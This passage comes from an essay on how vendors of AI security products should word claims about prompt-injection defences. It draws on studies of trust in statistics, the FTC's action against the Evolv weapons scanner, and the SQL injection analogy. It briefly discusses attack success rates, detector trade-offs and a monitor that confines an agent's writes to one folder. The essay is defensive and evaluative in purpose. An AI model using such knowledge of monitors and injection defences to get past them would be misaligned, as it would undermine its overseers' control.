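Chance could explain the small drop in trust caused by the range, but not the drops caused by the vague statement. Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. In a further trial with 1,531 readers of a live article on the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate did not measurably reduce trust in the figure or the statisticians.

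In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) studied trust in COVID-19 statistics among 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

These results suggest that a vendor loses little trust by writing "attackers succeeded in 15 per cent of scenarios, with an upper bound of 27 per cent", and may lose more by writing "no system is perfectly secure", which also gives the reviewer nothing to use. The evidence is indirect, because no attacker is trying to make official statistics wrong, and news readers do not have to approve anything. In one of the experiments, halving or doubling the range hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. A reviewer should pay much more attention to the range's width than those readers did.

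### Buyers and regulators

David C warns about products said to "stop" prompt injection, which gives a reviewer reason to be suspicious of the word itself. He has also noticed that many security professionals with a background in web applications assume prompt injection works like SQL injection. The overclaim is most convincing to these reviewers, because they have seen parameterised queries stop SQL injection completely and may think a product could do the same for prompt injection.

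In the Evolv case, an overclaim led to legal action. The FTC said in its complaint that the company's scanners were in more than 800 schools in 40 US states. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent. Evolv introduced a new setting in 2023 to detect more knives, but told customers that it would still miss some and might cause more false alarms.

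The complaint also challenged claims that the scanners ignored harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70 per cent compared with metal detectors. A detector can catch more weapons by raising more alarms, the same trade-off as with PIGuard. A vendor that advertises only the detection rate leaves out the false alarms that came with it.

The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (26 November 2024) describes the complaint's first count as concerning "false and unsubstantiated claims" about how well the scanners work. The word "unsubstantiated" matters to any vendor of AI security products because it concerns the evidence a company has for a claim. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that claims about technology "need to be backed up".

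The proposed settlement would bar Evolv from misrepresenting its scanners' accuracy, false alarm rates or test results, and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. The FTC's commissioners voted 5-0 to approve it. No court had ruled on the FTC's allegations, and Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing* reports that the company denies wrongdoing.

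The case concerned a physical scanner sold to schools, so it does not settle how the FTC would treat a vendor who called a language model immune to prompt injection. But the reasoning carries over easily, because in both cases a buyer who cannot test the product relies on an absolute claim about a detector or model that will sometimes fail.

### Understating a real guarantee

A vendor worried about overclaiming may underclaim instead. Suppose the maintenance agent's developers have a sound monitor that blocks every write outside the documentation folder, but they tell the reviewer only that it "helps reduce the risk of unauthorised changes". The reviewer will reasonably read this as a claim about a tendency and ask for an attack success rate. If even one change to the release script is unacceptable, no such rate will be good enough, and the reviewer may refuse a write tool that was safe to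 approve. If the reviewer does approve it, the team may repeat the attack tests after every model update, even though the monitor's guarantee does not depend on the model.

A reviewer can make the same mistake on their own by applying the 7 per cent starting point to every security claim. They would then reject the path check because trained defences fail, even though they could find out whether the check works by reading its code.

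Parameterised queries show why it matters to recognise a guarantee as one. David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare after a decade of breaches led to better defaults and methods. Developers had also tried filtering out suspicious text. If everyone had described parameterised queries as just another way to make attacks harder, developers would have had less reason to prefer them to filters.

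In experiments by Sah and colleagues, when people could see the results, an accurate but unconfident adviser was rated slightly less credible than a confident one in the first study, and in the second the difference was small enough to be chance. Without feedback, the unconfident adviser had much less influence. A developer who understates a guarantee but attaches the code and configuration may therefore waste only some of the reviewer's time. If the developer attaches nothing, the reviewer has no reason to look for the guarantee.
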